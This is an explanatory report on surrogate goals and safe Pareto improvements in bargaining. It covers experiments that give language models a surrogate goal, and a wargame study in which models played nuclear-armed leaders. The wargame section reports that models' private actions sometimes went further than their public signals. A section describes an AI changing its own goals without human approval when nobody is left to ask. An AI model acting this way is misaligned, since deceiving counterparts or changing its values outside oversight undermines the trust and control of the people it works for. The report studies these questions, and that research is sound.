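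The agent also has to respond to the threat of burning money in the same way as it responds to the threat of adverts. Bob would prefer it to ignore the burning of money, which can't hurt him. But if the agent gave in to that threat only half the time, the threat would be worth 25 to the rival, and the rival would go back to threatening adverts. Bob therefore has to let his agent give up a $150 market to prevent something that wouldn't harm him. Once the rival has threatened to burn money, Bob would gain by overriding the agent, but a rival that expects him to do so will threaten adverts instead.

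Finally, the rival has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. If Bob gives his agent the goal but the rival takes it for a trick, the rival threatens adverts and the agent responds as it would have before. Bob is then no worse off than without the surrogate goal, as Baumann points out, but no better off either. Bob might instead only pretend to have changed his agent. That could work for a while, but a rival that saw through it would threaten adverts again.

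### Why would the rival switch?

If all the conditions hold exactly, the rival is indifferent between the two threats, so it may still choose adverts. Bob can break the tie by making the agent slightly more likely to give in to a threat to burn money. If the agent gives in 61% of the time instead of 60%, that threat is worth 52.5 to the rival, and Bob's expected loss rises only from 90 to 91.5.

Alternatively, the agent could give in less often to threats of adverts. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option but warn that some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal, for instance out of incompetence. If such a rival threatened adverts and the agent gave in to those threats only half the time, Bob would expect to lose 275 instead of 250.

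A small concession may not be enough if the rival knows something that Bob doesn't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that privately knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example in reputation or through the reactions of third parties. In the advert example, suppose Bob knows only the most that the rival could lose by burning $100, beyond the money itself. He then has to make his agent give in more often to be sure of deflecting the threat.

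| Largest possible extra cost of burning $100 | How often the agent must give in | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | 90 |
| $25 | 64% | 95 |
| $50 | 67% | 100 |
| $100 | 71% | 107 |

Even the last of these is much better for Bob than losing 250 to a threat of adverts. But the concession also goes to rivals that have no extra cost and would have switched without it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this as a trade-off between deflecting more threats and keeping a strong bargaining position.

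A rival might also threaten the surrogate goal and the original goal at once, to maximize the pressure on the agent. Baumann notes that caring more about the surrogate goal than the original one doesn't prevent this. He suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that an extortionist who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a bigger sphere. Money has this property, since the rival can always threaten to burn more of it. The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the original one. "Prevent murder" would be a poor choice for someone who fears death, because a single death threat would target both goals.

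An extortionist may have less reason to switch to threatening a surrogate goal if one act would harm several people. Suppose the woman's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her, so the extortionist may prefer the death threat. Baumann would like people with similar goals to have similar surrogate goals, but he admits that this would be difficult to coordinate. Some people might also gain by choosing a surrogate goal other than the one assigned to them.

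*CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* suggests that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If the rival has already bound itself to run adverts unless Bob leaves, it can't switch to burning money, even if Bob's agent would sincerely object to that. So Bob has to act early, but he isn't racing to put the rival at a disadvantage, and the rival has no reason to stop him.

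### Would threats become more common?

Surrogate goals encourage no extra threats if the rival finds burning money exactly as attractive as running adverts, but the concessions in the table do encourage some. If the agent gives in 60% of the time, threatening to spend $100 is worthwhile only for a rival that stands to gain more than $67. If the agent gives in to two thirds of threats to burn money, that threshold falls to $50.

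A harmless threat may also be easier to make. Death threats are illegal, but threatening to make a platinum sphere might not be, so an extortionist who is afraid of prison might only be willing to threaten the sphere. Baumann therefore argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats as attractive as they were before. Making them more attractive helps extortionists gain resources, while making them less attractive may lead extortionists to punish the agent, through its original goal, to discourage others from doing the same.

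This balance is hard to keep because threats can become easier or harder to carry out. New mining technology could make platinum cheap, for example. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a different surrogate goal for each situation, so that it is always about as easy to threaten as the original one. A goal of preventing money from being burnt comes close to such a rule if the agent considers burning a sum as bad as the harm the same threatener could have done with it. Someone with no way to hurt Bob would then gain nothing by threatening to burn money. But the agent may misjudge what each threatener could have done.

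### Keeping the goal out of everything else

An agent that hates to see money burn might waste Bob's resources on preventing fires that have nothing to do with him. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine one campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Baumann suggests two remedies. One is to have the agent object to something that almost never happens by itself, such as the creation of a sphere of an exact size. The other is to make the agent care about such a sphere only when someone creates it to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to tell threats apart from ordinary trade, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult. A supplier who will stop deliveries unless Bob pays more could be making a threat or an ordinary business demand.

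If Bob could reliably detect threats, he could even choose a surrogate goal whose violation he would welcome, such as preventing the rival from giving $100 to a hospital. If he then refused a threat and the rival carried it out, the hospital would get $100. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle.

But the less a surrogate goal affects an agent's everyday decisions, the less reason others have to believe the agent has it. People usually infer what an agent values from what it does. An agent that often acts to protect Bob's business shows that it cares about the business, but if it never acts to stop anyone from burning money, others can't tell from its behavior that it cares about that too. In his later essay, Baumann says that an agent could spend some resources on its surrogate goal to prove that the goal is real, though he would prefer AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

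Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar idea independently, objected that the agent wouldn't keep the new goal. Once the woman really cares about the platinum sphere, she has the same reason to protect it from threats as she had to protect her life. She could add another surrogate goal, or simply stop caring about the sphere. Baumann replies that an agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are, though he isn't sure this is a satisfactory solution. A ban on all changes could also stop the agent from making improvements nobody has thought of yet. He thinks an updateless agent avoids the problem, because it can treat threats against the sphere as seriously as threats against its life without changing its goals.

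### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the surrogate goal from the advert example, in what they believe is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios in which someone makes a threat, then reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would waste the money on something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

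The model had to advise the target either to give in or to refuse. The researchers asked for 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it would advise giving in. They wanted a model with the surrogate goal to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as the unmodified model gave in to ordinary threats.

The researchers first had to change how the models responded to threats in general. Some models seemed never to give in, which would have made the test trivial because they already treated all threats alike. Others, including capable models, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers suspect this is because people in the training data rarely make a threat without some reason to think it will work. They added long instructions telling the models to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly or empty ones. The experiment therefore measures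 how well a surrogate goal works in models that already have detailed instructions about threats.

They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat the burning of money like an ordinary threat of the same cost.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples in which it responds to the burning of money as it would to the ordinary threat.
- A three-step procedure divides the task among separate prompts.
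- A variant of the three-step procedure uses a model fine-tuned for the second step.

In the three-step procedure, a model first checks whether someone in the text threatens to burn their own money. If so, the model rewrites the text in a new conversation, replacing that threat with the one the threatener would otherwise have made. In a third conversation, the model reads only the rewritten text and decides whether to give in. If the model finds no such threat in the first step, it responds to the original text as usual.

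The conversations are separate so that the model making the decision doesn't know that the actual threat is harmless. If it knew, it might refuse more often, or the mention of surrogate goals might lead it to answer more like a game theory textbook. If detection and translation were perfect, the model would be certain to respond to threats to burn money as it does to ordinary threats, even if it understood surrogate goals poorly.

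In two versions of the fine-tuning data, the prompt described a threat to burn money, but the example answer discussed the ordinary threat and never mentioned burning. Fine-tuning on these mismatched examples worked surprisingly well. Training a model on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

### How closely the responses matched

The researchers measured error by taking the difference between the two probabilities of giving in, squaring it and averaging over the scenarios. If a model gave in to each ordinary threat 60% of the time and to each threat to burn money 50% of the time, the error would be 0.01. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

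With only 20 answers per scenario, chance alone produces some error. A model with a 50% chance of giving in to each threat might give in to one 9 times and to the other 12 times. In such a case, chance would add an average of 0.025 to the squared difference between the two rates, far more than the errors the researchers wanted to detect. They therefore subtracted an estimate of this noise, so an estimated error can come out slightly below zero.

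Fine-tuning had the lowest error, the three-step procedure had slightly more, and the single prompt had much more. A surrogate goal should not change how models respond to ordinary threats. For these threats, the estimated errors of fine-tuning and the three-step procedure were below zero, so any change was too small to detect, but the single prompt noticeably changed the models' responses.

To look for side effects, the researchers used another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 950 of them the fire is an accident, and in the other 266 someone plans to burn the money. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that the model would act to save the money.

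| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The single prompt also affected unrelated tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, apparently because it refused more questions. The similarly capable GPT-4 was unaffected on these tests, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and values. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on the standard tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall because it combines a close match with the smallest side effects.

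The two best methods are harder to compare than their ranking suggests. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, and tested it on 32 scenarios kept out of its training. With the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had results. If it mostly refused the more violent threats, those 55 may not be typical. The more reliable results for the three-step procedure therefore come from other models.

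All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and there appears to be no published replication on newer ones. More capable models may be better at detecting and translating threats, which would help the three-step procedure. Their response to the single prompt is harder to predict, because the more capable models in the experiment weren't consistently less prone to side effects.

The experiment also had no real opponent. The scenarios only stated that someone was threatening to burn money, so the experiment couldn't show whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

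The agents also had only two possible responses. In a real market, Bob could answer the rival's adverts with his own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning banknotes would be. The adverts might also provoke a third company to join the conflict, which burning banknotes would not do. The translation step would then need to predict how the whole conflict would have developed.

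## Agreements that make failed bargaining less costly

Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal without asking his rival. If both sides sign a contract before they bargain, they can also change what happens when bargaining fails. Like a surrogate goal, such a contract can be a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change that leaves nobody worse off, however the original game would have gone. Two players can therefore accept an SPI even if they disagree about who will win.

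### Two drivers who both expect to win

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the game of Chicken with one extra action to show how binding payments can benefit both players. Driver B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B 0 whether A dares or swerves. Without a payment, B would never concede, because swerving gives B 1 or 3. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no outcome of ordinary Chicken totals more than 6. If the drivers can make binding payments, B could concede and A could pay B 4, leaving each with 4 instead of the 2.67 they expect in the random equilibrium.

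As with a coin toss, the drivers may still refuse. Suppose each plans to dare and thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will too. Each then expects daring to be worth 5 − 14 × 0.05 = 4.3, so both turn down an equal split that gives them 4 each. No other split works either, because together they want at least 8.6 and there is only 8 to divide. Both then dare, having underestimated the chance that the other would, and they crash.

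### An agreement that leaves the winner open

The drivers can sign a contract that sets a procedure for settling the matter, instead of one that names a winner or a split. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their words at the same time. The contract then binds them to do what the table prescribes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game because the words have no effect apart from the contract. The table lists A's payoff first.

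| What the drivers choose | Ordinary payoffs | Payoffs under the contract | How they produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |

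The first step in constructing such a contract is to remove strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Conceding is worse for B than swerving, so removing it leaves ordinary Chicken. In larger games, removing one action can make another strictly dominated, so the process repeats until no such actions remain.

The next step is to build a new game with the same strategic structure. Every remaining action needs a counterpart in the new game, and each player's new payoff must equal *mv* + *b*, where *v* is the old payoff and *m* is greater than 0. Game theorists call two such games isomorphic. Here the rule is 0.5*v* + 2.5 for both drivers, but it can differ between players.

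Finally, no new payoff can be lower than the one it replaces, and at least one must be higher. The rule 0.5*v* + 2.5 raises every payoff below 5, the most either driver can get in ordinary Chicken, and leaves 5 unchanged.

The contract doesn't change the balance between daring and swerving. Against a driver who swerves, daring used to gain 2 and now gains 1. Against a driver who dares, it used to lose 10 and now loses 5. If the other driver dares with probability *p*, daring is worth

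−2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 7*p*,

and swerving is worth

3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − *p*.

These are equal when *p* is 1/6, as before. In the random equilibrium, each driver's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. Both still write "dare" one time in 36, but the lottery usually prevents a crash, so the probability of a real crash falls from 2.8% to 1.2%.

The two overconfident drivers also have a reason to sign. Each sees a 5% chance that the other dares, so the contract raises the expected payoff of daring from 4.3 to 4.65. A driver certain of winning would neither gain nor lose by signing.

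Making a crash less harmful without changing the other payoffs would backfire. If the crash payoff were −2 and the rest of ordinary Chicken stayed the same, each driver would dare 40% of the time in the random equilibrium. They would crash 16% of the time, and each driver's expected payoff would fall to 2.2. The contract avoids this by also raising the payoff for a driver who swerves.

The commitment race continues under the contract. If the drivers have one chance to bind themselves to writing "dare", each still takes it 19% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. But each driver's expected payoff rises from 2.35 to 3.68, and the probability of a crash falls from 5.4% to 2.3%. So the incentive to dare is the same but failure is less harmful, provided that the drivers sign before either has bound itself to dare on the road.

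### From representatives to tokens

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in 2022 for players who delegate a game to representatives. By default, the players tell the representatives their true payoffs. Instead, the players can agree to restrict the representatives to certain actions and give them different payoffs to pursue.

Suppose two countries send negotiators who can come armed or unarmed. Coming armed is better for each side whatever the other does, so both come armed and play Chicken. If both dare, they clash, and each side gets a payoff of −9. If both came unarmed, a clash would give each side −2 instead, and the other payoffs would be the same. The countries could order their negotiators to come unarmed but act as if the payoff from a clash were still −9. The negotiators would then dare no more often than before, and clashes would do less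 damage.

In general, an SPI of this kind exists if the original game contains a smaller game that matches the one left after removing dominated actions, and if each outcome of the smaller game is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart, with at least one better for someone. Finding one is NP-complete, so again there is probably no fast general method. The result assumes that players ignore strictly dominated actions and play isomorphic games in the same way.

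Each country also has to convince the other that its negotiator acts on the false number. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, replace this requirement with commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Courts or concern for reputation can enforce such commitments. The players can make their own decisions, and nobody has to inspect how they reach them.

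Their example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can send its navy or just make an announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is a dominated action, so the countries are left with a version of Chicken over the disputed part. If only one country sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each gets 2 if neither sends its navy and −10 if both do.

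If both claimed the whole seaway and only one sent its navy, the payoffs would be 8 and −1, a larger total than any default outcome offers. By drawing lots over outcomes like this one, the countries can turn each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. For example, the winner gets 5 and the loser 2 if the lottery gives the winner 8 two times in three and reverses the roles otherwise. When both send their navies, the rule requires −4 each, which an even chance of war or joint control would produce. (The table in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* lists −5.5 instead, which doesn't fit the rule.)

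Token games have a strict limit when the players can only draw lots. If a default outcome can't be improved for one player without hurting the other, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) must leave both players' payoffs from it unchanged. If a rule maps each payoff *v* to *mv* + *b* and leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore prove that a two-player game with two or more such outcomes has no SPI of this kind, unless those outcomes have the same payoffs. If the game has no such outcome, an SPI always exists. If it has exactly one, the answer depends mainly on whether that outcome is the best or worst for each player. Ordinary Chicken has three such outcomes with different payoffs, so a token game can't help if the players can only draw lots.

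Players can also make a simpler commitment, in which they promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether any such promise would be a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is NP-complete. At the other extreme, players might be able to prove what they would have done by default and bind themselves to a joint plan that depends on it. An SPI then exists whenever the default could lead to an outcome that can be improved on.

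### Burning, paying and betting

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* adds more ways for the players to carry out a token game. For example, they can destroy, or "burn", some of their own payoff, which can help because an SPI has to preserve each player's incentives. Suppose the drivers in Chicken with the option to concede can't pay each other. B already gets 5 when A swerves and B dares, and nothing can improve that outcome for A without hurting B. This fixes all of A's payoffs, so only B can gain. If both dare, a lottery in which they crash two times in three gives each −5. B keeps this, but A has to burn 4 to return to −9. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games where token games fail without burning, burning can help at most one of the players.

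Payments are more useful because they leave the total payoff as the only limit on what the players can arrange. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) always exists if every default outcome has a total payoff below the largest in the game. This is the case once B can concede, because the default total is 6 and the largest is 8. If some default outcomes reach the largest total, an SPI requires that one player get the same payoff in all of them. That payoff must be the player's highest or lowest, but not its only one.

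Ordinary Chicken fails this test. But if A got 6 for winning instead of 5, A's win would have a larger total payoff, 7, than any other outcome. An agreement could then raise A's crash payoff to −6 and also raise its payoff from swerving, while leaving B's payoffs unchanged.

For ordinary Chicken, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the drivers sell an outsider a ticket that pays 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. If both write "dare", they both swerve instead, which gives them 3 each, and each pays the ticket holder 12. That leaves them with −9 each, the same as in a crash, so their incentives don't change. But they have already shared the price of the ticket. An outsider who expects the random equilibrium would pay up to 2/3, and at that price each driver's expected payoff rises to 3, as high as if there were no risk of a crash.

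An SPI of this kind exists for nearly every game in which some possible outcome has a lower total payoff than another, if the outsider considers every default outcome possible. But the drivers mustn't make other commitments before the sale, because such commitments could make a clash more likely and so raise the price. The outsider must have no influence over the drivers, and they mustn't learn the price before they choose. The scheme also assumes that the drivers can pay any amount, but two states may have no way to pay a sum that would hurt them as much as a nuclear war.

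To see how often safe Pareto improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with three to nine actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1. They left out bets with outsiders, which in theory work in almost every game.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed deal | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| One fixed deal with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
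| Delegation | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Delegation with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Most of the rise to 46.3% comes from agreements that help only one player, who may have trouble persuading the other to sign. Averaged over all the games, token games with payments raised the players' total payoff by 0.15, compared with 0.05 for plain token games. These averages assume that every outcome left after removing dominated actions is equally likely. The games' payoffs were also random, unlike those in real conflicts, so the percentages are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how often they would work.

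### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that can read each other's programs don't need a token game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes a game in which each player submits a program that gets a second chance when bargaining fails. The players' beliefs about each other's programs may be wrong.

In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each owner is confident that the other's assistant will give way, so both assistants insist on their owner's favourite slot and the meeting doesn't happen.

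A renegotiation program contains the program its owner would otherwise have used. When two renegotiation programs interact, they compute what the original programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they act as the original programs would have. Here both could propose the third slot, which gives each owner 1 instead of 0.

The same method could make a war less destructive without preventing it. Suppose one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device.

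DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation is a safe Pareto improvement for any pair of original programs. They also show that each player prefers some renegotiation program to none, provided the player breaks ties in favour of renegotiating and is certain that others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate.

The programs may still fail to propose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Their main theorem guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In Chicken, that payoff is 1, which a driver gets by swerving while the other dares, so two drivers who would otherwise have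 crashed get at least 1 each.

The paper argues that a player can offer this much because the other player gets no more than it would have by giving in completely. The theorem again requires each player to be certain that the others won't respond to its offer by making its outcome worse.

The programs can't raise the guarantee by renegotiating many times, even if each renegotiation improves the outcome. Each player may offer only tiny concessions before the final round because it expects the other to make a large one then. If both do this, they end up barely above the guaranteed payoffs.

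### Do players treat equivalent games alike?

Token games and delegation depend on players treating isomorphic games in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, regard this as plausible in many settings. In their example, someone has to choose which of two games a pair of players will play. The first is a version of Chicken with a dominated action. The second removes that action and turns every remaining payoff *x* into 2*x* + 4. Every outcome of the second game is better for both players than its counterpart in the first, so the chooser should pick the second, even with no idea which equilibrium the players would reach.

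Multiplying every payoff by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the best choice for an agent that maximizes its expected payoff, as long as its beliefs about the other player carry over to the new game. An agent that cares about fairness might behave differently, because it could regard losing by 5 to 1 as an insult worth fighting over and losing by 5 to 3 as acceptable. The random-game experiment doesn't test this, because it counts the available SPIs without having anyone play the games.

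The assumption about dominated actions can also fail. Being friendly is a dominated action in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but programs that read each other can still use it in equilibrium. In the lopsided equilibrium, for example, one player gets 36.7 on average and the other gets 20. A contract for mutual friendliness, which gives each player 30, improves on mutual aggression but would hurt the player who expected 36.7. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing outcomes with what the original programs would have done.

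### Who picks the agreement?

A game can have many SPIs, and the players may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem in their 2022 paper. In Chicken with the option to concede, each of these agreements is an SPI if the drivers can pay each other:

| Agreement | A wins | B wins | Both swerve | Both dare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | −9, −9 |
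| 0.5*v* + 2.5 for each | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | −2, −2 |
| A gets 2 more | 7, 1 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | −7, −9 |
| B gets 2 more | 5, 3 | 1, 7 | 3, 5 | −9, −7 |
| Each gets 1 more | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 | −8, −8 |

A driver that is sure of winning would rather have a payoff 2 higher in every outcome than a less harmful crash, because it doesn't expect to crash. If both drivers feel this way, each insists on the agreement that favours it, and they may reach no agreement. They then play ordinary Chicken, which is better than a certain crash.

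Sauerberg and Oesterheld also used the random games to check whether the players would prefer different SPIs, again treating all the remaining outcomes as equally likely. Among games in which both players could gain, the players disagreed in about 63% of cases for token games with payments, but only 3% for delegation without payments. Payments make more agreements possible, but they also give the players more to disagree about.

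The guarantee from renegotiation partly solves the selection problem, because players can reach it without first agreeing on a particular improvement, but they may still fail to agree on anything better.

### Bargaining harder because failure is cheap

In April 2026, CLR published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which describes the problems CLR considers unsolved. DiGiovanni points out that an SPI makes everyone better off once they all use it, but that this doesn't guarantee each agent will agree to it. An agent may fear that its willingness to use an SPI will lead others to demand more, whether or not they agree to use it too.

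Chicken shows why the fear is reasonable. Suppose the drivers know that, if they both dare, renegotiation will give each of them 1 instead of −9. A driver who dares then gets 5 if the other swerves and 1 if the other dares, while a driver who swerves gets 3 or 1 in the same cases, so neither has any reason to swerve. If both therefore dare, each gets 1, less than the 2.67 they could expect in the random equilibrium without renegotiation. Renegotiation is still an SPI, because 1 is better than the −9 that the same choices would otherwise have brought, but knowing it is available has changed what the drivers choose. The token game doesn't have this effect, because it reduces both the harm from a crash and the advantage of daring against a driver who swerves.

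DiGiovanni identifies a related flaw in the programs that name sets of outcomes. They offer the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer depend on the opponent's restraint appears to fix this, but he says the researchers still have to confirm it formally.

He proposes two ways to define restraint. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't joined the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. For example, an agent that expects the other side to join might demand 60% of a pie whether or not the other side actually joins, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the other side wouldn't. That agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

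Under participation independence, the other side can be confident that joining won't worsen its bargaining position. Foreknowledge independence also protects against an unexpected refusal by the other side, because the agent hasn't raised its demands in reliance on the SPI. DiGiovanni doesn't know whether this stricter condition is necessary. Under either condition, the agents need to know what the others would have done in a situation that never arose, which is hard to verify. He suggests that giving an AI system a surrogate goal and delegating fully to it might avoid this problem, because others would only have to verify the change of goal.

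Oesterheld has raised a different objection, which DiGiovanni calls the justification gap. Suppose two countries are choosing between an SPI and honest instructions for their negotiators. The SPI is better however the negotiators would have played. But a country could also tell its negotiator always to dare, and the comparison with honest instructions doesn't show that the SPI is better than that. The work on renegotiation is meant to close the gap by showing that SPIs can improve on any original program.

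### When someone has already committed

How a commitment is worded can matter as much as how firm it is. Once both drivers have bound themselves to dare on the road, no contract can prevent a crash, because the lottery that would have given them −2 requires both to be free to swerve. If they have instead promised to dare in whatever game they end up playing, they can still sign the contract and keep their promise by writing "dare".

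If only A has committed to daring on the road, B will swerve and A will get 5. A then has no reason to sign a contract under which B might win. The drivers can still make an ordinary deal in which B concedes and A pays B 2, leaving A with 6 and B with 2 instead of 5 and 1.

If neither driver has committed yet, a difference in how fast they can commit is less of an obstacle than under the boomerang protocol. Suppose both drivers know that A will be able to commit first. If they sign the token contract and A then commits to writing "dare", A gets 5, as it would have without the contract, and B gets 3 instead of 1.

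DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players choose their programs simultaneously. According to the CLR agenda, unpublished work that hasn't been fully checked suggests that the main argument doesn't need this assumption. An agent that moves first might try to influence the other by broadcasting its commitment, which could change whether either agent wants an SPI.

Developers could also rule out SPIs by accident. In DiGiovanni's example, a company forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. But the system would have to judge correctly that nobody was left to ask and that the new goal was only a surrogate.

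DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but he isn't confident enough to rely on that. Early systems, or the people supervising them, might make hasty commitments that prevent their successors from using SPIs. In April 2026 he reported an informal impression that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. CLR plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, first in ordinary conversations and then in negotiations between AI agents.

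## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models make and answer threats, and several have used simulated nuclear crises. Nuclear threats are harder to make credible than the threat of a price war. Fighting a price war leaves the incumbent only 3 worse off than accommodating, so a modest penalty can make its threat credible. An all-out nuclear war could destroy the country that starts it, and it is hard to think of a penalty that would make starting one the better choice.

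Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a country can threaten to raise the risk of war instead of threatening war itself. It can put its forces on alert or move troops to a border. Each step creates some chance that events will get out of control, and both sides bear that risk until one of them backs down.

### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose winning a crisis is worth 10 to a country, conceding is worth 0 and disaster is worth −100. Let *r* be the probability that the country's next step leads to disaster. If it expects the other side to give way otherwise, the step is worth

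10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 10 − 110*r*.

This is better than conceding if *r* is below 1/11, or about 9%. The country would never choose certain disaster over conceding, but it may well choose a 5% chance of disaster. A threat to take such a step can therefore pass Selten's test, unlike a threat to start the war.

A country that is less sure of winning will accept less risk. If it thinks there is an even chance that the other side will give way, and plans to concede otherwise, the highest risk it will accept falls to 1/21, or slightly under 5%. If it is sure of winning and the prize is worth 20, this limit rises to 1/6. Each side therefore gains from seeming confident to the other, or from seeming to care a great deal about the outcome.

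Small steps can add up to a risk that neither side would have accepted at the start. Suppose each step carries a 2% risk, and a country always expects that one more will be enough. The next step then always seems worth 7.8. After five steps, the total risk is about 9.6%, which is more than the 1/11 (about 9.1%) the country would have accepted for the same prize. After twenty steps, it is about 33%. The country may have judged the danger of each step correctly, but it misjudged the other side when it expected it to give in, and the other side may be making the same mistake.

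### Three models and thirty options

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of different models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more nuclear weapons, and State Beta has a much larger army.

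In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move and then produces a public signal and a private action, which need not match. It picks the action from a list of 30 options. Payne assigned each option a value but gave the models only the descriptions.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
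| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments and tests |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Wider nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war |

Both sides act at the same time, and the side that chooses the higher-value option gains ground in proportion to the difference, which rewards a model for going further than its opponent. A lead of 5 points wins the game. Until one side has used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities gains no more ground than an option worth 350. After that, large nuclear threats gain more.

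Payne added random accidents. Any action worth 125 or more has a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the list, depending on how dangerous the model judges the situation to be. Only the side that has the accident learns that the move was accidental.

This resembles Schelling's shared risk but differs in two important ways. First, an accident can lead to all-out war only from an option worth 725 or more, so lesser nuclear actions carry no immediate risk of disaster. Second, the result counts as mutual destruction only if both sides reach 1,000 in the same turn. A side that reaches 1,000 alone gains ground, so the disaster usually falls on its opponent.

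### What the models announced and what they did

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
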